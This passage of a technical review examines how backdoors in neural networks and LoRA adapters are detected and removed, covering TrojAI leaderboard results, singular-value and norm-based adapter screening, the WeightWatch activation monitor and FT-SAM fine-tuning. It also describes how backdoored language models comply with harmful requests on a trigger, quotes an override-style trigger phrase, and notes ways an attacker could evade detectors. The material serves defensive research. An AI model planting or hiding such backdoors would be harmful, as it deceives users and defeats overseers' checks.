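Weight screening is usually much faster than trigger inversion. ICSI needed about ten minutes to screen all the models in round 12. Purdue reports that existing trigger-inversion scanners took an average of 50 hours on one object-detection model, while round 10 allowed ten minutes per model. Its own scanner took a few hundred seconds because it tested only the most promising combinations of class and location. But in round 13, ICSI extracted so many features that screening the whole set took 34 hours.

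SRI also combined the methods by using candidate triggers as inputs and analysing the gradients of the weights instead of the weights themselves. This raised its round 11 score from 0.68 to 0.90, but the approach scored only 0.51 in round 13, perhaps because the candidate triggers didn't activate the backdoors.

### Larger models

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight screening becomes much less effective on large, complex architectures, where the trace of a backdoor is statistically insignificant. The most direct evidence comes from ICSI, which held the dataset and trigger type fixed and found that detection accuracy fell as the models grew.

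This could happen if the backdoor's effect is spread over many weights. If planting a backdoor moves the weights a total distance of 1, spread evenly over n weights, each weight moves by 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 weights and 0.001 for a million. A change of 0.001 could easily be lost among the ordinary differences between clean models. A detector that knew the exact direction of the move could combine the small changes and recover the full distance, but it has to learn that direction from reference models.

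ICSI warns that its comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size. Larger models produce more features, so the detector needs more reference models to avoid overfitting. Network design also matters, and backdoors may be easier to detect in ResNets than in VGG networks.

The leaderboard results are mixed as well. The evaluation team recorded which sealed models each of the better detectors had judged correctly, then used decision trees to find which model properties made a difference. In the PDF malware round, detectors were right about 83.1% of networks with seven or more layers and 89.7% of shallower ones. In the Android malware round, they did better on deeper networks, with 95.0% for those with five or more layers and 87.0% for shallower ones. These figures combine weight screening with other methods, but ICSI's own entries in round 11 don't follow a simple size rule either. They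 were right about 87.8% of ResNets, 83.1% of vision transformers and only 76.5% of MobileNets, which are compact networks designed for phones.

The conjecture about spare capacity may explain more than the effect of model size. A task with fewer classes should leave more of a network's capacity unused, and detectors did worse on models trained for such tasks. In round 11, they correctly classified 76.2% of models with fewer than 15 classes and 86.9% of the others. In round 13, the figures were 73.0% for fewer than six classes and 83.2% for six or more. This fits the conjecture, but the number of classes also changes what a detector has to compare.

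The evidence for weight screening is thinnest for large language models. The chapter on weight analysis gives no scores for the language-model rounds. SRI built a version of its detector that read raw weights instead of histograms, which raised its score on the small PDF networks from 0.67 to 0.80. But analysing ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights needed more than the 24 gigabytes of memory on SRI's graphics card, so SRI used this version only in the PDF round. The April 2024 language-model round also supplied only 12 reference models, while linear weight classification generally needs about 50.

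Purdue and SRI both achieved a perfect ROC-AUC in that round by running the models. Purdue's detector, BAIT, looks for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. It adds each token in the vocabulary to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same highly probable sequence. SRI looked for sequences that the model had memorised unusually strongly.

These perfect scores come from only 12 sealed models, all fine-tuned from one version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. If six had backdoors, a random ranking would be perfect once in 924 attempts, so luck is unlikely to explain the scores. The backdoors were easy to expose, though. A model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given only the first word. The organisers later switched to backdoors that changed the meaning of an answer, for example by steering it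 towards an advertisement for a fictional product. Reese and colleagues expect that subtle triggers, such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation, will make traditional detection computationally infeasible on large language models.

### Detectors that fit only their own round

A detector trained on reference models can memorise those models instead of learning what backdoors have in common. NIST checked for this in round 4 by comparing scores on the published set with scores on the sealed test and holdout sets. Purdue's first entry did poorly on all three. The next three overfitted, doing very well on the published models but poorly on both sealed sets. The fifth did better on the sealed sets and was the first to pass the round, even though it did worse than those three on the published models.

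In the round where NIST compared the two, test scores were not much better than holdout scores, so teams don't seem to have learned the answers through repeated submissions.

A detector that works on unseen models from one round may fail on those from another. NIST ran detectors from image rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from all three. An entry from ARM and the University of California San Diego did well on round 3 but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. The team included developers of the row-average test, but Reese and colleagues don't state which method this entry used. Purdue's later entries transferred better, and some of those written for round 4 also did well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3.

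All three rounds involved image classification, so this was a fairly easy test of transfer. NIST couldn't run most detectors on other kinds of model because each team had written its detector for a particular task and type of input. Reese and colleagues report that the same general technique could work in another domain, but that adapting it took the teams considerable work. NIST also tried to run older image detectors on the round 11 models, but after a software upgrade the detectors could no longer load the files.

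ICSI's method scored 0.99 on PDF and Android malware classifiers but 0.72 on models that detect malicious network traffic. The drop could come from the new domain, the larger networks or the smaller number of reference models. The malware classifiers were small, fully connected networks, while the traffic models were ResNets. ICSI had 120 reference models for each malware round but only 48 for the traffic round. NIST repeated the traffic task in March 2024 with 384 reference models, and detectors in general still did worse than in other rounds, so a shortage of reference models is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

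ICSI's cross-entropy on the traffic models was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Its ROC-AUC of 0.72 shows that it ranked the models better than chance, but it often assigned high probability to the wrong answer. A defender with a single suspect model has no other models to rank it against and must rely on that probability.

### Weak backdoors

An attacker may not need a trigger that works every time. Reese and colleagues cite BackdoorLLM, a benchmark of attacks on language models. In that benchmark, backdoors with a low attack success rate (ASR) still greatly increased the success of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer requests it should refuse. A weak backdoor might also be harder to detect, since planting it may take a smaller change to the weights.

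In round 4, detectors performed worse on models that had low accuracy on poisoned data. The organisers probably counted the attacker's chosen answer as correct, in which case this accuracy is close to the attack success rate (ASR). But they did not control it when they built the models, so another property of those models could explain the result.

The results of later rounds conflict. In round 10, detectors correctly classified 87.5% of the backdoored models with better precision on poisoned images and 74.6% of those with worse precision. Round 13 showed the opposite, with 72.4% for the models with better precision and 91.4% for those with worse precision. In the Android malware round, detectors correctly classified 93.7% of models on which the attack succeeded less than about 17% of the time, and 85.7% of those on which it succeeded more often. The leaderboard data therefore don't support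 a general rule that weaker backdoors are harder to find. The data also combine different detection methods, which could hide a relationship that holds only for weight screening.

It is also unclear whether poisoning more of the training data makes a backdoor easier or harder to detect. In their analysis of round 4, Reese and colleagues first report that backdoors became harder to detect when more of the data contained the trigger, but then list a low share of triggered data as a cause of difficulty. In the 2021 question-answering round, detectors correctly classified 87.5% of models with fewer poisoned examples and 78.5% of those with more. Fields and colleagues had found the opposite in image classifiers, where their row-average test gave higher scores to more heavily poisoned models.

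NIST may also have excluded some of the weakest backdoors when it selected models. It left 28,235 models out of the rounds because they either missed its accuracy requirements or were surplus.

### What the sealed models left out

Even 19,264 models cover very little of what an attacker could do. In round 4, the settings the organisers controlled allowed about 900 million different models, and NIST's analysis covered roughly 300. The text rounds used words and phrases as triggers but had no equivalent of an image filter, which changes the whole input. NIST warns on the leaderboard's website that a score applies only to the dataset tested and doesn't measure a detector's general quality.

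Teams also knew more than most defenders would. The organisers usually gave them labelled models made in much the same way as the sealed ones, whereas a defender has to guess the attacker's method. Round 13 was closer to the defender's situation, so its poor weight-screening scores may be a better guide to how well screening would work in practice than the near-perfect scores elsewhere.

TrojAI's results mostly measure how well detectors find backdoors whose makers were not trying to beat them, because the organisers didn't build each backdoor to defeat the detectors that teams had submitted. This makes the detectors' failures more worrying, since a determined attacker could be expected to hide a backdoor better. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* describes a separate competition that included a track for evasive backdoors, and Huster and colleagues note that its networks contained attacks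 designed to avoid detection.

### Natural trojans and false positives

Some networks respond to triggers that nobody planted. For example, if a network has accidentally learned to associate grass with cows, someone who discovers this can exploit it by adding grass to a picture. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans".

Strong natural features were a particular problem for trigger inversion, which searches for a pattern that changes one class into another. The search can find a natural feature of the second class instead of a planted trigger. Purdue found many such cases in round 2, where the organisers had not used adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist deliberately altered inputs. In object detection, a patch could change the answer more than half the time even when the model had no backdoor. Purdue's searches often recovered only an approximate version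 of a real trigger, which worked 50–70% of the time, so success rate alone couldn't always distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one.

Purdue researchers developed a filter called Ex-Ray to deal with these false positives. Suppose a scanner finds a pattern that makes a network classify pictures of Alex as Brian, and the two men differ only in their noses. Ex-Ray first finds the smallest set of neurons whose values it can swap between pictures of Alex and Brian to reverse both classifications. It then finds the neurons that account for the effect of the suspicious pattern. If the two sets overlap substantially, the pattern is probably giving Alex something like Brian's nose, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. If they don't, the pattern works through something other than the normal difference between the classes, which suggests a planted trigger. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one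 existing scanner, ABS, by 17–41% and that of another, Neural Cleanse, by 25%.

TrojAI's labels recorded whether the organisers had planted a backdoor, so flagging a natural trojan, a similar weakness that nobody planted, counted as a false positive. That scoring is right for a defender who wants to know whether someone tampered with the model. But if the defender wants to know whether the model is safe to use, the alarm may be correct, because an attacker can exploit the weakness however it arose. A false-positive rate measured against TrojAI's labels may therefore overstate the number of useless alarms.

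Weight screening does little to help the defender tell these cases apart. It returns a score but no trigger to test, and its false positives can have other causes. For example, pruning a model or storing its weights at lower precision can change the weight distribution in ways that resemble a backdoor or hide one. One of the TrojAI teams suggests using weight screening as a fast first check and running trigger inversion on the models it flags. Trigger inversion can supply a candidate trigger for the defender to examine, but it won't catch backdoored models that weight screening missed.

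## Screening LoRA adapters and other fine-tuning updates

A defender who has a LoRA adapter, or who knows which base model someone fine-tuned, can examine the weight update ΔW without the rest of the network. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, show why this helps. A linear layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix, so for the same input the fine-tuned and base layers' outputs differ by

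W_post·a − W_base·a = ΔW·a.

If the base model is clean, any backdoor must have entered through ΔW.

Subtracting the base weights doesn't by itself help a linear classifier, but it makes differences in norms and other measures of size much easier to see. Suppose a base matrix has a norm of 100, an ordinary update has a norm of 1 and a poisoned one has a norm of 1.03. If both updates are perpendicular to the base, the fine-tuned matrices have norms of about 100.0050 and 100.0053, which are almost impossible to tell apart. After subtraction, the norms differ by 3%. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried their detection method on fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base, it was perfect on some models and close to random on others.

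Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's leaves the changes for the legitimate task mixed with those for any backdoor. A harmless adapter for solving maths problems also changes many weights, and a detector has to distinguish such changes from an attack.

### A detector based on singular values

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a backdoor is usually a simple rule. Learning to link one trigger to one response should change the weights along fewer directions than learning an ordinary task, so a poisoned update should be more concentrated. The paper measures this concentration using the update's singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. A rank-16 update has at most 16 nonzero singular values.

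The detector examines one layer of the model, by default layer 21. It uses the updates to four matrices in the layer's attention block, which passes information between tokens. These matrices, or projections, compute the block's queries (q), keys (k), values (v) and output (o). The procedure has five steps:

1. Reduce each update to a small core. QR factorisation writes a thin matrix as Q times R, where Q has perpendicular columns of length 1 and R is small and square. Applied to B and to the transpose of A, it gives B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A. Therefore ΔW = BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ. The outer matrices don't change any singular value, so the r × r core M = R_B R_Aᵀ has the same non-zero singular values as ΔW. For a 1,000 × 1,000 update of rank 16, M has 256 entries instead of a million.
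2. Calculate five statistics for each update. They are the largest singular value σ₁, the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), the energy share E, the entropy H and the kurtosis K. Kurtosis is high when a few entries of ΔW are much larger than the rest.
3. Join the statistics for the four projections into a list of 20 numbers. Standardise each number by subtracting its mean over the training adapters and dividing by its standard deviation.
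4. Fit a logistic regression that converts the 20 numbers into a score between 0 and 1.
5. Choose a threshold on adapters held back from training. If the two groups' scores don't overlap, the threshold lies a quarter of the way from the highest benign score to the lowest poisoned score. With scores of 0.2 and 0.8, it would be 0.35. If they do overlap, the detector uses the threshold with the largest difference between the share of poisoned adapters caught and the share of benign ones flagged.

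The energy share and entropy both describe how evenly the update spreads over its singular directions. Each singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values gives a share π_j. The energy share E is the largest π_j, and the entropy is H = −Σ π_j log π_j.

For singular values (8, 1, 1), the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the energy share E is 0.8 and the entropy H is 0.64, using natural logarithms. For (4, 3, 3), the shares are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so E is 0.4 and H is 1.09, just below the three-value maximum of log 3, or 1.10. The more concentrated update has a higher energy share and lower entropy. Doubling the second set to (8, 6, 6) would double its norm but leave E and H unchanged, which is useful if training settings change the size of the whole update but not the proportions of its singular values.

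### Perfect scores on familiar triggers

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested the detector on adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each base model, they used 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for calibration, and another 50 of each for testing. The benign calibration adapters came from eight datasets covering instructions, reasoning, question answering, code and sentiment classification. Half of the poisoned adapters responded to the rare token "cf" and half to the phrase "Important update:". Poisoned examples made up 1%, 3% or 5% of the training data.

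The detector classified all 300 test adapters correctly. To see which statistics mattered, the team also tested each one alone on the calibration adapters. The table gives each statistic's ROC-AUC, averaged over the four projections.

| Base model | Largest singular value | Frobenius norm | Energy share | Entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
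| Gemma | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The two measures of size were the weakest for every model, while the best statistic differed between models. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calculated these figures without regard to whether poisoned adapters score higher or lower on a statistic, because the direction can change from one model to another. A fixed rule such as "low entropy means poisoned" may therefore fail on a new model.

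Some direct evidence suggests that the main singular direction carries the backdoor. In the Llama adapters, the team translated this direction of the output update into vocabulary tokens and looked for "HACK" and its variants, which belonged to the attacker's chosen output. They recorded the position of the first such token in a list of 20, or 21 if none appeared. The average position was 4.75 at 5% poisoning, 9.59 at 3% and 20.35 at 1%. The attacker's output was therefore often legible at 5% poisoning but almost never at 1%. Since the detector made no errors at any of these rates, it must also use less obvious traces.

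The calibration and test adapters had the same two triggers, however, so the experiment doesn't show whether the detector would recognise a backdoor with another kind of trigger. The benign test adapters also reused four of the eight calibration datasets, with different random seeds. The paper's abstract describes the test as covering code and classification tasks, but the table of test adapters lists neither.

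*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) detects backdoored adapters by applying a convolutional neural network to the update itself instead of calculating statistics from it. For Llama-2-7B, the detector stacks the query and value updates from all 32 layers into a block of 64 matrices, each 4,096 × 4,096. The convolutional layer reduces this block of over a billion numbers before the rest of the network classifies the adapter. To train and test such detectors, Sun, Cong and colleagues built PADBench, a collection of 13,300 adapters.

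PEFTGuard was 98–100% accurate when the training and test adapters came from the same attack. This held for seven base models, including Llama-2-13B, so it did not fail on larger models as some detectors for full networks had. Sun and colleagues then trained it on one attack and tested it on others, using adapters that sort news articles by topic. The triggers were a rare word, a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical writing style. The table gives accuracy, followed by ROC-AUC.

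| Trained on | Tested on rare word | Tested on fixed sentence | Tested on sentence structure | Tested on writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% / 1.00 | 50% / 0.67 | 50% / 0.72 | 50% / 0.66 |
| Fixed sentence | 54% / 0.85 | 98% / 1.00 | 54% / 0.89 | 64% / 0.97 |
| Sentence structure | 57% / 0.83 | 61% / 0.85 | 99% / 1.00 | 95% / 0.99 |
| Writing style | 50% / 0.80 | 50% / 0.72 | 50% / 0.85 | 100% / 1.00 |

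A detector that gave every adapter the same label would get an accuracy of 50%. PEFTGuard's ROC-AUC was well above 0.5 in all these cases, so it still ranked the adapters better than chance, but its threshold was in the wrong place. For example, the detector trained on fixed sentences ranked the writing-style adapters almost perfectly but classified only 64% of them correctly. A defender who doesn't know the attack has no examples to use to correct the threshold.

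Training on more attacks considerably improved accuracy on unseen ones. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on three attacks, using a loss function that draws examples of the same class together, and averaged the parameters of three such classifiers. The averaged classifier was 90–95% accurate on the fourth, unseen attack. The trigger words in PADBench's rare-word attack include "cf", which is also one of the two triggers in Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' benchmark. Their 20 statistics might transfer better than PEFTGuard's raw weights, but their experiments didn't test this.

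### One layer, one rank and one model family

By default, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues applied LoRA at rank 16 to the attention projections of layer 21, and the detector examined the same layer. They varied the rank and layer to see how well the two groups separated, using a combined score that is only meaningful for comparing settings. At layer 21, the score was 0.61 for rank 8, 0.79 for rank 16 and 0.75 for rank 32. The choice of layer mattered more. At rank 16, the score was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27, so a backdoor in an early layer might be much harder to find.

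Many adapters also change the model's MLP blocks, which process each token separately after attention, and this detector does not examine them. Lelle tested where the backdoor operated in one of his adapters by running it on triggered inputs and replacing some of its internal values with those of a clean adapter. The attack succeeded on 73.3% of these inputs before any replacement, and on 3.3% when he replaced the output of the last MLP matrix in layers 18–21. For the attention value matrix, the most effective four-layer replacement reduced the success rate only to 46.7%. Lelle compared only one clean and one poisoned adapter and did not test the other three attention matrices. Poisoning slightly enlarged the attention updates too, so a detector might still find a trace there even if the backdoor operates mainly in the MLP blocks.

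Each base model needs its own calibration. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues averaged the five statistics over each whole adapter and compared adapters across their three models. The adapters grouped mainly by base model rather than by whether they were poisoned. PEFTGuard similarly needs a new classifier for a model with matrices of a different size. This need not take thousands of reference adapters, since Sun and colleagues reached 97% accuracy with 100 training examples and 100% with 200 on one set of Llama-2-7B adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker isn't trying to evade their detector, but suggest that an attacker who was could spread the update over more directions.

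### False alarms in a large repository

Sun and colleagues report that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 10,000 adapters by January 2024. A detector that flagged none of 50 benign adapters in a test could still raise many false alarms when screening that many.

If a detector's true false-positive rate is p, it will pass 50 independent benign adapters without a false alarm with probability (1 − p)⁵⁰. The largest p that gives this result at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

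(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

The test therefore can't rule out a false-positive rate as high as about 5.8%. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 adapters are poisoned and the detector catches all 10. At that rate, it would also flag about 580 of the 9,990 benign adapters, so only one alarm in 59 would be correct.

The true rate could be much lower, even zero. Combining the results for all three base models gives no false alarms in 150 adapters and lowers the upper bound to 2%, or about 200 false alarms per 10,000 adapters. But that calculation treats three separately trained detectors as one, so it is weak evidence about any one of them. A researcher would need to test about 3,000 benign adapters without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a detector's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, or about 10 per 10,000.

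The calculation also assumes that the test adapters are a random sample of those the defender will screen. Adapters in a public repository come from many developers, who choose different tasks, ranks, layers and training settings, so the false-positive rate there could be higher than 5.8%.

Even with 580 false alarms, the detector would reduce the number of adapters that need a slower test from 10,000 to about 590.

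### Do norms track the backdoor or the training settings?

Lelle's weight-screening results appear to contradict those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. He divided the Frobenius norm of each update by the square root of its number of entries, so that matrices of different sizes were comparable. He then calculated the standard deviation of these values across the 196 matrices each adapter changed. This standard deviation perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from 4 clean ones on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Most measures of singular-value concentration did little better than chance.

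The conflict may come from the choice of clean adapters. Lelle trained all of his on the same task with the same settings, so a small increase in norm stood out. Poisoning enlarged the MLP updates by about 2–3% on average and the attention updates by about 0.4–1.4%. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' benign adapters came from eight datasets, and ordinary differences between tasks could easily hide increases that small. Lelle's results are also partly consistent with the concentration idea, which predicts lower entropy in poisoned adapters. The average entropy of their MLP updates was lower, and it separated them from clean adapters with a ROC-AUC of 0.92.

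Four clean adapters are far too few to set a threshold for general use. Lelle set the threshold at the highest value among the four, so none of them could trigger a false alarm. Even if he had fixed it in advance and seen no false alarms, the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate would be 53%.

The measurement depends on training settings, including the LoRA rank. The table gives the spread of norms at three ranks, in units of 10⁻⁵, and the results of applying the rank-16 threshold of 10.52 to all three.

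| Rank | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | Clean flagged | Poisoned flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | 0 of 4 | 30 of 30 |
| 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Poisoned adapters had larger values than clean ones at every rank, but doubling the rank from 16 to 32 raised the clean values by about a fifth, much more than adding a backdoor did. A defender can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and calibrate for it. PEFTGuard was much less sensitive to rank. After training on rank-256 adapters, it was 96–100% accurate on ranks from 8 to 2,048.

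Random seeds are a harder problem, because the defender normally can't know or match the attacker's seed. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the spread of norms ranged from 5.78 to 6.32 in 4 clean adapters and from 5.73 to 6.42 in 19 poisoned ones, in the same units, and the ROC-AUC fell to 0.65. Changing the seed shifted the spread by up to 0.64 when the number of poisoned examples was fixed, while changing that number shifted it by at most 0.27 when the seed was fixed. The best of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried had a ROC-AUC of 0.70 and caught 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one.

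With 15 poisoned examples, the backdoors were more effective on the larger model, succeeding on an average of 96% of triggered inputs on the 7B model and 31% on the 1.5B model. Lelle attributes most of the variation in norms to the random starting weights, but the same seed also determined the order of the training data, so his experiment can't separate their effects.

On Llama 3.2 1B, the spread of norms again failed to distinguish poisoned adapters from clean ones, with a ROC-AUC of 0.56, but the average norm separated them perfectly. The test used three clean and three poisoned adapters. A random ranking would put all three poisoned adapters on top one time in 20, and Lelle tried many statistics, so he rightly treats the exact scores as unreliable.

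His own data also suggest that poisoned training examples affect the norms even when they don't produce a working backdoor. On the 1.5B model, single adapters trained with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples had norm spreads of 10.60, 11.01 and 11.13, all above the threshold. Yet the trigger worked on 0%, 0% and 1.7% of inputs, no better than on an adapter trained without poison. Four adapters trained with 15 poisoned examples had a lower average spread, 10.79, although the backdoor had begun to work at that number.

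Longer training doesn't explain the increase, because Lelle trained every adapter for 200 steps. Fitting examples whose labels contradict the rest of the data may require larger weight changes, whether or not the model learns to associate those labels with the trigger. If so, an adapter trained on accidentally mislabelled data could also be flagged. Lelle didn't test this by training a control group on extra mislabelled examples without a trigger. He also kept the optimiser settings, training duration and choice of matrices fixed, so his results don't show how much changing them would affect the norms.

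A result from PEFTGuard suggests that the trace can also depend on the fine-tuning method. After training on ordinary LoRA adapters, the detector was at least 99% accurate on adapters from three LoRA variants. On a fourth, AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training, its accuracy was 50% and its ROC-AUC was 0, meaning it ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every poisoned one. When Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on AdaLoRA adapters, it reached 100% accuracy, so these adapters do contain a trace.

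Lelle concludes that running the adapter gives a more portable test. He put about 20 different phrases in front of known prompt injections and checked whether any phrase made the adapter classify them as benign far more often than the average phrase. The threshold from the 1.5B model also worked on the small sets of 7B and Llama adapters he tried. But the test depends on guessing a phrase close to the trigger. When he planted a backdoor with the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X" and removed all similar phrases from the test, the clean and poisoned adapters' scores overlapped.

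### Monitoring a model with directions from its update

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, finds directions in ΔW that fine-tuning changed strongly and monitors them while the model runs. A defender can therefore wait for someone to use the trigger instead of guessing it. The method needs no reference models or examples of backdoors, but it is not strictly weight screening because it monitors the running model.

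For each layer, WeightWatch takes the updates to two matrices, the attention output matrix and the last matrix of the MLP block. It finds the 20 output directions with the largest singular values in each update, for a total of 40 per layer. For each token, the monitor calculates the cosine similarity between the layer's activations (its internal values) and each direction. It records the lowest and highest similarity seen so far for each direction in ordinary use. If any token in a new input has a similarity outside that range, the monitor flags the input and widens the range to include it.

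The false-positive rate falls as the monitor processes more ordinary inputs. If n inputs come from the same distribution, the newest has a 1 in n chance of having the highest value along a given direction and a 1 in n chance of having the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs. The actual rate may be lower, because the bound adds the chances for all directions as if alarms never coincided.

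Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on language models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The tests covered LoRA adapters, fully fine-tuned models and models with a backdoor planted through poisoned human feedback. In eight of the nine set-ups, WeightWatch flagged 93–100% of triggered inputs by the time the model had finished its answer. It also flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs by mistake. On a service that handles a million requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would mean 5,000 false alarms daily. These rates are per input, so they aren't comparable with those of the adapter detectors, which are per model.

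The exception was a LoRA adapter with several triggers, for which the monitor flagged only 66.67% of triggered inputs. Zhong and Raghunathan think this happened because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the conversations they used to set the normal range. Detection was much better when they repeated the experiment with other trigger words. Backdoors triggered by common words may therefore be harder to detect. The monitor also widens the normal range after every alarm, so a defender who ignores the first use of a trigger may not get a second warning.

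A backdoor may not appear as the strongest direction in a late layer. In one example, a model poisoned through human feedback, a direction that cleanly separated triggered from ordinary prompts came from layer 4 and was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix. A detector that examined only the largest singular value in layer 21 could miss it. However, this model was fully fine-tuned, not trained with a LoRA adapter.

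Zhong and Raghunathan also used the method to audit models before deployment. They collected the conversations with the most extreme values along each direction and read them. In models trained to forget the Harry Potter books, for example, this turned up many conversations about Harry Potter. The audit can reveal only behaviour that appears in the conversations available to the auditor, so it can't find a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger.

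## Removing a backdoor with sharpness-aware fine-tuning

A defender who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it without knowing the trigger. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the classifier's weights, and the Blended backdoor still worked on 82.22% of triggered images.

A higher learning rate moves the weights further but reduces clean accuracy more. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, fine-tuned classifiers carrying six different backdoors on 500 clean images. With a learning rate of 0.01, the average ASR fell by 85.24 percentage points and clean accuracy by 3.53. With a rate of 0.02, ASR fell by 94.55 points and clean accuracy by 7.04. Large steps can overwrite useful features along with the backdoor, and 500 images are too few to relearn them well. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning also takes larger steps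 but chooses them differently.

### How SAM takes a step

SAM looks for weights w that keep the loss low even after the worst small change ε:

min over w of max L(w + ε), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

Finding the worst change exactly would take too long. Foret and colleagues therefore treat the loss near w as a straight slope, L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ε·g, where g is the gradient ∇L(w). Only the term ε·g depends on ε. Among all changes of length ρ, it is largest when ε points in the same direction as g, so

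ε = ρg/‖g‖.

SAM then computes the gradient at w + ε, returns to w and steps against that gradient:

w ← w − η∇L(w + ε).

Because the formula divides g by its own length, ε always has length ρ, however small the gradient is. SAM can therefore compute a gradient outside the flat minimum where ordinary fine-tuning gets stuck.

The curve L(w) = ½aw² shows the effect. Take a weight w = 0.001, a perturbation radius ρ = 0.1 and a learning rate η = 0.01. On a steep curve with a = 100, the ordinary gradient is 0.1 and moves the weight by 0.001. SAM uses the gradient at w + ρ = 0.101, which is 10.1, and moves the weight by 0.101. On a shallow curve with a = 1, SAM's gradient is 0.101 and moves the weight by about 0.001. Even close to a minimum, SAM therefore continues to move weights much further where the loss is sharp than where it is flat.

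The update involves another approximation. The exact derivative of the SAM objective has an extra term because ε depends on w, but Foret and colleagues dropped it to save computation. When they included it in an initial test, their models surprisingly did worse.

### Larger changes for larger weights

Plain SAM limits the total length of ε regardless of how large each weight is. FT-SAM, which Zhu and colleagues developed to remove backdoors, lets ε change large weights more, because neurons with large weights tended to respond most to the trigger. It takes this adaptive limit from ASAM, a SAM variant meant to make sharpness independent of the scale of the weights. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged but can change its sharpness as plain SAM measures it.

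Let T be a diagonal matrix containing the absolute values of the weights, |w₁|, |w₂| and so on. FT-SAM requires ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ, which limits each weight's change relative to its size. To find the worst change, write ε = Tu. The limit becomes ‖u‖ ≤ ρ, and the estimated rise in loss, ε·g, becomes u·(Tg). By the same argument as before, the best choice is u = ρTg/‖Tg‖. Multiplying by T gives

ε = ρT²g/‖Tg‖.

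Suppose a network has weights w = (4, 1), the gradient is g = (0.1, 0.1) and ρ = 0.1. Then Tg = (0.4, 0.1), which has length 0.412, and T²g = (1.6, 0.1). FT-SAM therefore changes the weights by about (0.388, 0.024), while plain SAM changes them by (0.071, 0.071). Although both weights have the same gradient, FT-SAM moves the larger one 16 times as far. It changes the larger weight by 9.7% of its size and the smaller by 2.4%.

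FT-SAM repeats five steps:

1. Draw a batch of clean examples (256 images in Zhu and colleagues' experiments).
2. Compute the gradient g of the batch's loss at the current weights w.
3. Form T from the current weights and calculate ε.
4. Compute the gradient of the same batch's loss at w + ε.
5. Return to w and subtract η times the gradient from step 4. Zhu and colleagues set η to 0.01.

Each step of sharpness-aware fine-tuning needs two gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary fine-tuning. Five percent of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images is 2,500 images. A hundred epochs on those images take about 1,000 steps, or 2,000 gradient computations, which is roughly the work of ten ordinary passes through the full training set.

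Foret and colleagues compensated for SAM's extra computation in their own comparisons by making the ordinary runs twice as long. Zhu and colleagues ran both kinds of fine-tuning for the same number of epochs, so FT-SAM used twice as much computation. Doubling the length of ordinary fine-tuning might have narrowed the gap, but probably not by much, because its gradients were so small.

### Results on ten attacks

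Zhu and colleagues tested FT-SAM on ten backdoored PreAct-ResNet18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. For most attacks, they poisoned 10% of the training data. The table gives the ASR before and after each kind of fine-tuning on 5% clean data, and clean accuracy before and after FT-SAM.

| Attack | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after ordinary fine-tuning | ASR after FT-SAM | Clean accuracy before / after FT-SAM |
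|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target | White square | 93.79% | 1.70% | 1.63% | 91.82% / 92.21% |
| BadNets, all classes | White square | 74.42% | 1.16% | 1.03% | 91.89% / 91.87% |
| Blended | Faint whole picture | 97.71% | 82.22% | 4.91% | 93.44% / 92.44% |
| Input-aware | Varies with the image | 98.35% | 65.85% | 1.07% | 94.03% / 93.76% |
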